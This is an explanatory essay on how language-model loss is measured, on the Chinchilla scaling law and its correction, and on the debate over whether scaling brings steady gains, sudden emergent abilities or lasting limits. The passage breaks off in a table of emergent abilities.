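# Why training a language model might stop improving at poor performance: sudden and gradual gains from scale

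## How next-token training is measured, and four ways it could stop improving

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (usually a word or part of a word) that could come next. Modern language models are neural networks. Training adjusts their parameters, the numbers that determine their output for a given text, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program runs the network on a huge collection of text, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Nobody labels the text or supplies rules of grammar. Developers call the result a base model and later adapt it into a chatbot or a coding assistant.

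Before large models existed, nobody knew how much a network could learn from next-token prediction alone. Grammar, facts and reasoning all help to predict the next token, so a network that kept improving at prediction might acquire all of them. It might also stop improving when its text was fluent but shallow. In 2020, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* listed the reasons he had once had for expecting improvement to stall. One was that models of the existing design would "saturate at poor performance" whatever anyone did. To judge that worry, we need a measure of performance and a definition of saturation.

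### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is also the quantity that training reduces. At each position in the text, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these penalties. The penalty is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

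Suppose the text begins "She filled the kettle and made a" and goes on "pot of tea."

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| pot | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| tea | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| . | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.151 |

Half of the total loss comes from "pot", which the model assigned a probability of 10%. The loss would be the same whether the other 90% went to "cup" or to "giraffe", because it depends only on the probability of the token that occurred.

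Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the notation of a university lecture, Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, with n tokens w₁ to wₙ:

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = exp(L)

The perplexity here is exp(1.151), or about 3.2, so the model did as well as one that chose evenly among 3.2 tokens at every step. An untrained model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,000 and a loss of 10.8. Because the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, some researchers call it log-perplexity, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

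Comparing two models by loss per token is risky because labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model has "pot of" as a single token and gives it probability 0.08, the same probability the first model gave the two words in sequence. Both models give the whole phrase the same probability, but the second model's loss is 1.54 instead of 1.15 because the same total is averaged over three tokens instead of four. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists tokenizers, training regimens and datasets among the things that make scores hard to compare across model families.

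Measuring bits per character removes the tokenizer's effect from the comparison. Penalties are in bits when the logarithms are base 2, and in nats when they are natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The example's penalties total 6.64 bits and the phrase has twelve characters, including spaces, so both models score 0.55 bits per character. Scores still depend on the text, because a phrase about kettles is easier to predict than a page of philosophy.

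In 1951 Claude Shannon measured human prediction in the same unit. He asked people to guess upcoming characters of English, and estimated its entropy (the average uncertainty about the next character given the preceding text) at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Gwern takes about 0.7 as the human level and describes training as a descent towards it. Guessing characters at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers the loss to about 5, learning spelling lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together lowers it to a little under 3. At about 2 bits sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a sample can pass as human for a few sentences.

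Those steps are an illustration, and one figure in the same essay fits them poorly. In 1996 Teahan and Cleary reached 1.46 bits per character with an n-gram model, which only counts what followed the last few characters in its training text. By Gwern's account, such models should have started to fall behind at about 2 bits. The figures may not be strictly comparable, because some texts are harder to predict than others, but a score between 1 and 2 doesn't prove that a model has learned to do much more than count.

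His more important point is that the interesting abilities account for very little of the loss. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a person called Janelle has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that picks "he" or "she" at random. Keeping track of whether a character in a story is alive or dead reduces the loss by far less. The abilities people care about most would therefore appear only with the last, smallest reductions in the loss, if they appeared at all.

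### A formula for the loss, and a correction to it

The best-known account of how loss falls comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the resources used, to the final losses:

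L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the irreducible loss, which no predictor can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. After "made a", for example, both "pot" and "cup" are reasonable. As the blogger Dynomight writes in *First principles on AI scaling*, language would contain no information if it were deterministic. A/N^α is the shortfall of a perfectly trained network with only N parameters compared with the ideal predictor. All the networks here are transformers, like GPT-3. B/D^β is the shortfall from training on a finite sample for a finite number of steps. Sample size and the number of steps increase together in these experiments, since the models saw most of the text about once.

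Both fractions keep shrinking but never reach zero, so under this formula more parameters and more text always help, though each equal gain takes a larger increase than the last. A scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 had no constant term, so its curve approached a loss of zero, which would mean that text was perfectly predictable. A forum post, *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes*, points out that Kaplan's paper itself predicts that such a pure power law cannot continue indefinitely.

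Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the constants were inaccurate. They recovered 240 of the runs from a plot in the DeepMind paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01, and refitted the same formula. The table shows the original values with the extra digits they found in the DeepMind paper's source files.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
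|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

Two mistakes explain the gap. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The DeepMind team's larger mistake was averaging the fitting error over runs instead of summing it, which made the numbers so small that the optimiser stopped before finding the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake produced confidence intervals so narrow that, by the replicators' estimate, obtaining them would have required some 600,000 training runs.

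The correction matters for anyone who reads E as a property of language. Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built on its own advice, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.92 with the original constants and 1.97 with the refitted ones, but the part of that loss still open to improvement falls from 0.23 to 0.16. Halving the data term takes about eleven times as much text with the original β and under seven times with the new one.

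The value of E is also specific to one mixture of text and one tokenizer. OpenAI reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on its internal code, far below the supposed floor of 1.69, but the two figures don't conflict because they are for different text. The best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and training data also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for the compute used to train Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, Hoffmann's formula recommends 40 billion parameters, while his team's estimate on another web dataset, C4, is 73 billion. Part of that difference comes from the estimation method, since the C4 figure was not based on the formula.

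Hoffmann and colleagues define E as the loss of an ideal predictor, but they estimate it from transformers alone. If transformers of every size missed some regularity in text, the extra loss from missing it would never shrink, and the fit would count it as part of E. The estimated E may therefore include a limit of the architecture (the network's fixed design, as opposed to its size) as well as the unpredictability of text. More runs with the same architecture cannot separate the two.

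### What a fit to past runs can promise

The scaling law is best supported as a guide to how many training tokens to use per parameter. Training compute C is roughly proportional to the number of parameters N times the number of tokens D. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses this relation to substitute for D in the loss formula, then differentiates with respect to N to find the minimum. The constant E drops out. The best ratio of tokens to parameters then varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so it hardly changes with compute when the exponents α and β are nearly equal. The refit gives a ratio of about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the model DeepMind built. The faulty constants implied about 70.

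That advice also held outside the range of the experiments. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, roughly 190 times as much as the largest of DeepMind's fixed-compute runs, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

Forecasts of the loss itself far beyond the fitted runs are much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Hoffmann formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure missed the best fit by 2% to 180%. But better optimisation does not remove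 the problem. On an artificial dataset, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

Researchers also choose the form of the equation. Hoffmann's version adds separate contributions from parameters and text, and *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a law that couples them. On one collection of runs, when both laws were used to predict results for models larger than any in the fitted data, the coupled law's error was 0.47 and the additive law's was 1.48. At the farthest points the gap nearly closed (2.32 against 2.46). *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys the field and traces disagreements between published studies to choices such as the equation, the training set-up and the optimisation method. Hoffmann and colleagues saw some curvature in their own results, which meant that small and larger models gave different projections,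 and they left this for later work.

Loss also depends on factors other than N and D. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (Beren, 2026) adds the numerical precision with which signals pass through the network, the noise in the training signal and the quality of the optimiser. A problem with any of these can make the loss flatten, though none of them appears in the formula.

So a good fit is decent evidence that the next moderate increase in scale will lower the loss, but poor evidence of where the loss will level off.

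### What a flat line can mean

Saturation here means that the model has stopped improving for good, even with more of the resource being scaled. Several other things can produce the same flat curve.

One is a plateau, a stretch of a single training run in which the loss, plotted against training time, hardly moves before it falls again. Training longer gets past it. Anyone who stops the run during a plateau will mistake it for saturation.

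A shortage of training text looks similar on a graph of loss against model size. If the model grows while the text stays fixed, the formula's curve levels off at E + B/D^β. The model has saturated in the narrow sense that more parameters no longer help, but more text would lower the loss again. Dynomight calculates that no amount of compute spent on GPT-3's dataset could have matched PaLM, a later Google model with more training text. Likewise, a small model's loss levels off even with unlimited text, and a larger model would lower it. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, points out that running out of data or compute does not refute a scaling law, since the law only describes what would happen with more. The comment adds that, for practical purposes, a law has failed once nobody can use it to make models better. Both readings are legitimate, and people who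 argue about whether "scaling has stopped" often hold different ones.

The loss curve also flattens as a model nears the irreducible loss, which is success rather than saturation at poor performance. An architecture that had reached its own limit would produce the same flat line, and a graph of loss alone can't distinguish the two because nobody knows what the irreducible loss is. OpenAI concedes this about its own measurements. If a different design scored a lower loss on the same text, split into the same tokens, that would show the first had not reached the irreducible loss. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near the irreducible loss while each small gain brings a larger jump in intelligence. The slowing follows from the arithmetic, but the larger jumps are a conjecture.

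In the last case, the loss keeps falling while the score on some task stays flat. This can happen because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a piece of reasoning, and a model goes from even odds between two candidates for that token to certainty. Its loss improves by 0.69 divided by 10,000, or 0.00007. Learning the standard wording of legal notices could lower the loss by far more without changing the score on any reasoning test. Dynomight adds that a model can reach a low loss on a pile of garbage by becoming good at predicting garbage. His own attempt to relate loss to scores on BigBench, a large collection of language tasks, used only three models, and he told readers not to trust it. Ability can also improve without a lower loss. When a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, its capabilities rise sharply, but OpenAI notes that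 its perplexity does not improve at all.

### The four doubts

Gwern doubted what he calls the pretraining thesis, which holds that a model that predicts text as well as a person must understand what a person understands. On this argument, once a model has learned the easy regularities of text, its remaining loss comes from harder material such as causality, logic and the motives of characters. Gwern found the logic impeccable but was unconvinced, because it does not show that training will ever reach such a low loss, just as many algorithms would solve artificial intelligence in theory but only on computers larger than the universe.

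He gave four ways next-token training might fail in practice. The subtle regularities might be so rare and so obscured by noise that learning them would take more text than exists. The models might be far too small, able to learn only surface signals until they were made absurdly larger. Abstraction might need an entirely different architecture, in which case the existing one would stop improving. Or the model might keep learning more literal facts and phrasing forever without learning anything deeper.

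In the formula, a lack of text means that the data term is too expensive to reduce, and a lack of size means the same for the parameter term. The effect of a wrong architecture would be absorbed into E. Endless surface learning is the hardest possibility to test because the loss would keep falling as predicted, so neither the formula nor a longer loss curve would reveal the problem.

Gwern concluded that "apparently, it would've worked fine," for two reasons. GPT-3's loss continued the trend from smaller models, with no sign of levelling off. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters (in-context learning), and did so far better than its predecessor GPT-2, which was over a hundred times smaller. He thought even recurrent networks, the older design that transformers displaced, would probably have worked with enough compute and data.

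One of the numbers behind his enthusiasm looks wrong. He writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the higher figure is in bits and the lower one appears to be in nats. With both in nats, the loss fell from 2.3 to 1.73, about a quarter. If anything, the smaller improvement makes the new abilities more striking and harder to foresee. He says in his essay that he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that they would appear where they did.

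GPT-3 alone could not settle all four doubts. It showed that the loss had not stalled by 175 billion parameters and that abilities beyond writing fluent prose had appeared. It did not show how much text further gains would need, and Hoffmann and colleagues soon concluded that models of its generation had been trained on too little text for their size. It also could not show whether a different architecture would have learned more from the same data, or how much of its apparent skill came from surface patterns. Answering those questions requires experiments that vary text, size and design separately, and loss figures from models well beyond GPT-3's scale, both of which researchers have since produced.

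## Three views of what larger training runs can reach

GPT-3 persuaded some researchers but not others, and they still disagree after several generations of larger models. Some expect steady improvement for as long as developers keep adding text, parameters and compute. Others agree that the loss will fall steadily but expect particular abilities to appear at thresholds nobody can predict. A third group thinks that learning from text has limits that no feasible increase in scale will remove. The groups overlap, since Gwern, the best-known advocate of the first view, also proposes a mechanism for the second, and one of the sharpest doubters accepts almost everything he claims about the loss.

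### Steady improvement

Gwern's description of a model's loss falling from 8 bits per character towards the human level of about 0.7 also explains why learning slows down without stopping. The model first learns how common each letter is, and it learns this quickly because every character of text is evidence. A developer who seldom checks the model might never see this stage. Words take longer, because there are many thousands of them and any particular one may be missing from a dozen passages.

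The model next learns which words tend to appear together. After "Jefferson", it predicts better if it puts some probability on a "W", and if the W comes, nearly all of it on "ashington". Near 2 bits, it has begun to use small words as evidence. In "Jefferson was President after", for example, the word "after" narrows down what can follow, though the model may still write, wrongly, that Washington was President after Jefferson. From here on, the useful evidence is rare and spread over long stretches of text, and each further reduction of a tenth of a bit takes more training than the one before.

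A wrong pronoun adds so little to the loss because the penalty is averaged over all the text around it. Gwern's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." A model that has not learned gender splits its probability evenly between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of loss, the base-2 logarithm of 2. A model that always predicts the right pronoun with certainty adds none. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. Such choices are less frequent in ordinary prose. If there were one in every thousand characters, mastering pronouns completely would lower the loss by 0.001 bits per character.

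He concludes that the last bits are the deepest, where only reasoning will correct a mistake such as saying that ice cream melts in a freezer. He compares this to people, who nearly all pick up a mug or walk downstairs equally well and differ mainly in rare decisions, one of which can put someone in prison. A tiny improvement in the average matters a great deal if it comes from those decisions. He also quotes Collobert and colleagues, who asked in 2011 whether a model could learn grammar and the nature of the world from the 0.2 bits that separate people from simple n-gram counters.

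However, text can be hard to predict without being deep. Some of the errors a model still makes near the end of training involve obscure facts, such as the middle name of a minor politician or the wording of a by-law. Gwern concedes in his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that a model will memorise an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning. Facts lower the loss a lot, while a correct inference only rarely helps predict the next token.

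Gwern expects training to get as far as reasoning because general procedures eventually become a simpler way to predict the text than memorising it. For example, a network can store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general procedure for adding would occupy, so memorising is easier at first. But a collection the size of the internet contains far too many sums to store. The memorised table has to grow with the number of examples and the procedure does not, so at some point learning to add becomes the simplest way to predict the sums. Gwern expects the same of other skills, given a network large enough to hold the general solution and text varied enough that shortcuts fail. The general claim, which he calls the strong scaling hypothesis, is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, larger networks trained on more varied material will acquire more sophisticated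 behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on all of it.

His projections of how far this might go are openly speculative. Continuing the curve from GPT-3's loss of about 1.73, he projected a loss of 1.24 for a model trained with a thousand times the compute. He said he didn't know what such a model could do and knew of nobody who did. He guessed that people predict text with about half GPT-3's error. If so, matching them would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He called this extrapolation irresponsible, and it has two weaknesses. The formula he used, like Kaplan's, leaves out the irreducible loss, so it implies that any loss can be reached with enough compute. His estimate of human error also comes from patchy benchmarks, including an OpenAI claim for which he could find no source.

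The blogger nostalgebraist gave a different argument for gradual progress in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021). Because the training penalty is logarithmic, raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% reduces the penalty as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore rewards small improvements most where the model is worst. As a network grows, its extra capacity should go first to the kinds of text it predicts worst, and it should become passable at everything before it is excellent at anything. On this account, a skill appears gradually, with the model seeming to understand 10% of the time, then 11%.

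This is a good reason to expect smooth improvement on average, but a weaker reason to expect it in each skill, since a network may be unable to learn a tenth of a skill even when a tenth would help. In the summer of 2021, nost knew of one exception, GPT-3's arithmetic. A note added that November mentions early results from BIG-Bench, whose organisers had shown two tasks on which performance improved smoothly and two on which it rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

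### Thresholds

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, uses training for the high jump as a comparison. An athlete's jumps get higher a little at a time, but a record of only whether they clear a one-metre bar will show weeks of failure and then, within a short time, almost constant success. The post treats both the gradual improvement and the sudden one as real.

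The standard definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near random guessing up to some critical point and then climbs well above that level, so extending the line from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The definition doesn't set a size at which an ability must appear. Wei and colleagues note that better training text might produce an ability with fewer parameters or less compute, and that poor or scarce text might delay it. The paper also lists such abilities, though its scoring of them is disputed.

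The loss can fall along a predictable curve while a single ability appears suddenly, because the loss is an average over all text. The 2022 Anthropic paper *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues) compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than a single day. Its clearest example is three-digit addition by the GPT-3 models. Those under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing earns 25%, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

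The paper is mostly a warning about what developers can and cannot know before they train a model. Because loss is predictable, a company can work out in advance what a given improvement will cost, which makes a large model a safer investment. But the company still can't tell which abilities the model will have, including harmful ones. Ganguli and colleagues add that some abilities stay unknown even after training, until someone happens to type an input that calls for them.

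The simplest explanation for a threshold is that many tasks need several things to go right together. A long calculation or a chain of reasoning fails if any step fails. Windows on Theory illustrates this with coins. As the chance of heads on one coin rises slowly, the chance that all of a large number of coins land heads stays near zero and then rises sharply. In a comment on nost's essay, a researcher who writes as janus gave the arithmetic for a task of a hundred steps. The table adds a task of ten steps.

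| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets 90% of the steps right still looks hopeless at the long task. Cutting its error rate tenfold makes it succeed often, and a second tenfold cut makes it fairly dependable. Janus added that people can build checks around a model that errs occasionally, but those checks also fail when the model errs constantly, so usefulness can increase even more abruptly than accuracy.

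In reply, nost asked why ordinary writing doesn't behave like this. A paragraph is also a chain of a hundred or more choices, yet the quality of generated prose had improved smoothly. One reason is that a slightly odd word does not ruin a paragraph the way a wrong digit ruins a sum. The other is that even small models choose acceptable words nearly every time, so they start close to the bottom row of the table. Multiplying errors produces a visible jump only on tasks where a single mistake ruins the answer, and only while scaling is raising the model's accuracy on each choice through the middle of the table's range.

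In principle, developers could predict thresholds of this kind. If they knew the steps in a task and could test each one, improvement on the steps would warn them of a jump on the whole task. This probably wouldn't help much, according to Windows on Theory, because people often don't know how to break a task into steps until somebody has solved it. Even a perfect forecast of the loss might then fail to show which tasks a model could do that one trained with a tenth of the compute could not.

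If other explanations are right, improvement would come with less warning. In Gwern's account of addition, a network that has stored many sums is replaced by one that has learned to add, and the number of stored sums doesn't indicate how close the change is. Wei and colleagues suggest that the depth of the network could also be a cause. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, so a task with a certain number of sequential steps may need at least a comparable number of layers. A network with too few layers would fail even if it handled each step well. They also suggest that answering questions from memory requires enough parameters to hold the facts. They offer these as intuitions, and write that there were few compelling explanations for the pattern.

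A jump in a score is also poor evidence of what has changed inside a network. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object to how the word "emergence" is used. In physics, a property is emergent when a few new quantities describe a system accurately without tracking its parts, whether or not the property appears suddenly. Engineers, for example, can work out how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and mass, without following single molecules. To show emergence in a language model, they argue, researchers would have to find new and more compact representations that the model uses to perform the task, whether or not its score jumped. That is a higher standard than Wei's definition. Gwern's story about addition fits it better than the coin tosses do, because coins can all land heads without any internal reorganisation.

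Believers in thresholds conclude that they should be patient with tasks that models still fail, which Wei and colleagues describe as prime candidates for future emergence. When GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, for example, OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture, but a larger model of the same general design later managed it. But this argument for patience applies to any failure, because a model just below a threshold and a model that will never learn the task both score at chance. Researchers can't tell them apart without some measure of performance on the parts of the task.

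### Lasting limits

The best-known argument that text cannot be enough is a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A sends. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer in B's place.

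The octopus can handle small talk. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult and asks for an opinion, the octopus can send back the sort of praise B used to give, and A, who knows what a coconut is, interprets the reply as meaningful. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, and none of the old messages are similar enough to this request for it to copy a reply, so A gets no useful help.

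The story illustrates Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system given only one side of this relation cannot work out the other, however many examples it gets, just as nobody could learn what a program does by reading its code without ever learning what the instructions do. They allow that other kinds of data, paired with text, could supply some of what is missing.

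Gwern's thesis and the octopus argument have more in common than it seems. The octopus fails to predict what B would have said about the bear, and the loss measures exactly this kind of failure. If every lack of understanding eventually shows up as a failed prediction, then a model with a low enough loss on varied enough text would have no such lack, which is Gwern's thesis. They differ on whether text can teach a model what it needs to know to respond to the bear attack. The octopus had heard only two people chatting. A language model has read accounts of bear attacks, instructions for making spears and a lot of physics, so the bear scene is less informative about such a model than about the octopus. The claim that text alone cannot teach meaning survives this reply, but in a form that no prediction score could confirm or refute.

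Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, objects on more practical grounds. He grants that language models are useful. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor whose fund has a stake in AMI Labs, he says that they have a market but will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he attributed their success to language being easy. He said that they pass the bar exam and write code, but that there are still no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere. That July, in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he called them essentially useless for video and industrial sensor signals.

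LeCun's argument is about planning. To choose an action, a person or a machine has to predict the result. LeCun calls the predictor a world model, and in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he argued that building one requires training on images, video, sound and scientific measurements. He also wants to change what the model predicts. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes his proposed design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). JEPA predicts a compressed summary of what comes next, without the detail, rather than the exact next token that a language model predicts. On command, a robot running one version moved objects it had never seen before.

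LeCun also compares quantities of data, according to TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*. He says a competitive model is trained on roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of text, close to all that is freely available. The same number of bytes of video, at 2 megabytes a second, lasts about 14,000 hours, roughly what a four-year-old has seen while awake. The comparison makes the supply of text look small, but it doesn't show how much a learner can extract from either source, because successive video frames repeat one another much more than successive sentences do.

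LeCun claims that a model could predict text as well as anyone and still be unable to act sensibly in a kitchen, so his view doesn't imply that the loss on text will stop falling. Even if he is right about robots, he could be wrong about what text-trained models can do in law, mathematics or programming, where the work consists largely of symbols. Both he and the people who take the opposite side have companies to promote. His had raised over $1 billion by the spring of 2026.

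Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks themselves limit what larger training runs can reach. Since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he has argued that they do well on cases close to their training examples and break down on others. People, he argues, also use rules that contain variables, so someone who understands addition can add two numbers that nobody has added before. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that scaling laws are observed regularities, like the long run of improvement in computer chips, and may stop holding. He also wrote that they concern prediction, which he does not accept as a measure of comprehension. He has since stressed that language models have no explicit model of the world that they keep up to date, citing systems that can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal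 moves. He proposes combining neural networks with software that manipulates symbols, and in 2026 he was still making these criticisms of the newest models.

Marcus and Gwern therefore disagree about whether a network trained on enough sums learns to add, or only memorizes a very large number of sums and interpolates between them. Experiments can address this question, so it is a better way to test the two views than arguing about whether the network has "understanding".

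The narrowest doubt, and perhaps the hardest to answer, is nost's. nost breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps. First, more compute and text will keep lowering the loss. Second, the loss could in principle fall all the way to the irreducible level. Third, a model that reached that level would have a large share of all human abilities, since writing a textbook or playing both sides of an economists' debate is producing text. Fourth, each feasible increase in scale makes models smarter by enough to matter. The first three steps can be true while the fourth is false. The argument matters in practice if the abilities people care about need ten times as much compute, but not if they need a hundred successive tenfold increases. Those abilities might even depend on a final reduction in loss too small for any ordinary test set to detect.

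We therefore can't infer from perfect prediction what the next training run will do. Evidence for the fourth step has to come from past increases in scale, and in 2021 that meant GPT-3's advantage over GPT-2. nost thought this advantage was much less clear than people assumed. On most of the tasks OpenAI compared, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained further on each task. Either GPT-3 had far more ability than prompting could bring out or the extra size had added little, and the published tests could not show which. A better test would give the model a direct incentive to do the task well, as an experimenter does for an animal by putting food at the end of a maze. In a later note in the essay, nost acknowledges that researchers had already begun to do this with smaller GPT models, which then matched BERT models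 of similar size.

The essay's forecast has held up less well than its reasoning. It predicted that larger models would be useful "but banal", and not smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, though nost no longer stood by all of it when publishing it in November 2021. A 2026 Transformer article about researchers who doubt scaling described current models as capable of many long and complicated tasks without supervision, and found little hard evidence that scaling would stop working soon. Those models are an imperfect test of the forecast because developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded. Their abilities alone therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from lower loss on text.

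### Where the views part

Researchers disagree less about whether jumps are real than their terms suggest, because a model can improve smoothly at each step of a task while its success at the whole task rises suddenly. They still dispute whether every jump happens this way, in which case finer measurements of smaller models would have shown the improvement beforehand, or whether some jumps reflect a change in the method the network uses.

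The three groups differ more over what holds a model back. Ganguli and colleagues compare text, parameters and compute to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where the scarcest one limits the result. On this view, which expects steady gains, every obstacle is a shortage of one of the three. Believers in thresholds often think the model lacks size or depth, since half the necessary network may give none of the ability. LeCun points to the kind of data, as do Bender and Koller, and Marcus points to the design. In the discussion under the essay, nost also leaned towards design, arguing that transformers seem very good at compressed memorisation and poor at search. The commenter added that so much is left to memorise that a deficit in the architecture could stay "invisible for a long time" while the loss kept falling.

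According to the pretraining thesis, a model needs understanding to reach a low enough loss. Krakauer and colleagues would still ask how a model worked, even if it predicted text as well as a person does. A calculator is good at arithmetic, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it cannot turn one of its procedures into an idea for use elsewhere. A vast collection of such procedures might predict text well, but Krakauer and colleagues reserve "intelligence" for doing more with less, through a few ideas that carry over from one subject to another. Gwern would reply that the collection grows too bulky to compete, which may be true for arithmetic but less so for subjects that come up rarely. nost raises the opposite possibility, that a model may know much more than it writes, because much of its training text is mistaken and predicting that text well includes reproducing the mistakes where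 they are likely to occur.

Each camp would therefore explain a stalled training run differently. On the steady view, the run is short of text, parameters or training time, and the loss should resume its earlier decline once the developer finds out which and supplies more of it. If the developer increased all three together and the loss still didn't fall, while another predictor did better on the same text, that would be strong evidence against the steady view.

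People who believe that abilities appear at thresholds would first check whether the loss is still falling. If the loss is falling while the task score stays at chance, they would continue training, because they expect this pattern before an ability appears, though they can't tell from it how soon that will happen. If the loss has also stopped falling, they can't count on gains in single-step accuracy to produce a sudden gain on a multi-step task, because that accuracy has stopped rising too. Only a change in the network's method, such as switching from recalling memorized sums to adding, could then restart improvement.

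Bender and Koller, like LeCun, would expect more text to keep improving the model's prose, so such a run need not stall. But the model would be no better at dealing with a bear or a sink full of dishes until it got some other kind of data. Marcus would expect errors on unfamiliar cases to persist whatever happened to the loss, and would change the design. On nost's account, a run that seems to have stopped improving may still be improving. nost mentions a suggestion by Sharma and Kaplan, two researchers who study scaling, that the structure in data may be shaped like a pancake, broad in some directions and very thin in others. A model would learn the broad directions first. Its progress would then slow, because only a far larger network can learn anything from the thin ones. If the abilities people are waiting for depend on those thin directions, the curve would look flat for as long as anyone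 could afford to keep training.

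## Whether sudden gains in ability are real or produced by the scoring

The evidence for thresholds consists of graphs of test scores against model size. A jump on such a graph might come from the method chosen to score the answers rather than from the model. Since 2022, researchers have checked this by scoring the same answers in other ways, training the same model many times, and plotting scores against loss instead of size.

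### The scores that left chance

Wei and colleagues reviewed published results and noted the scale at which each ability first rose above guessing. The table gives some of their entries. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and LaMDA is a Google model built for conversation.

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written-out steps, after further training | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
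| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
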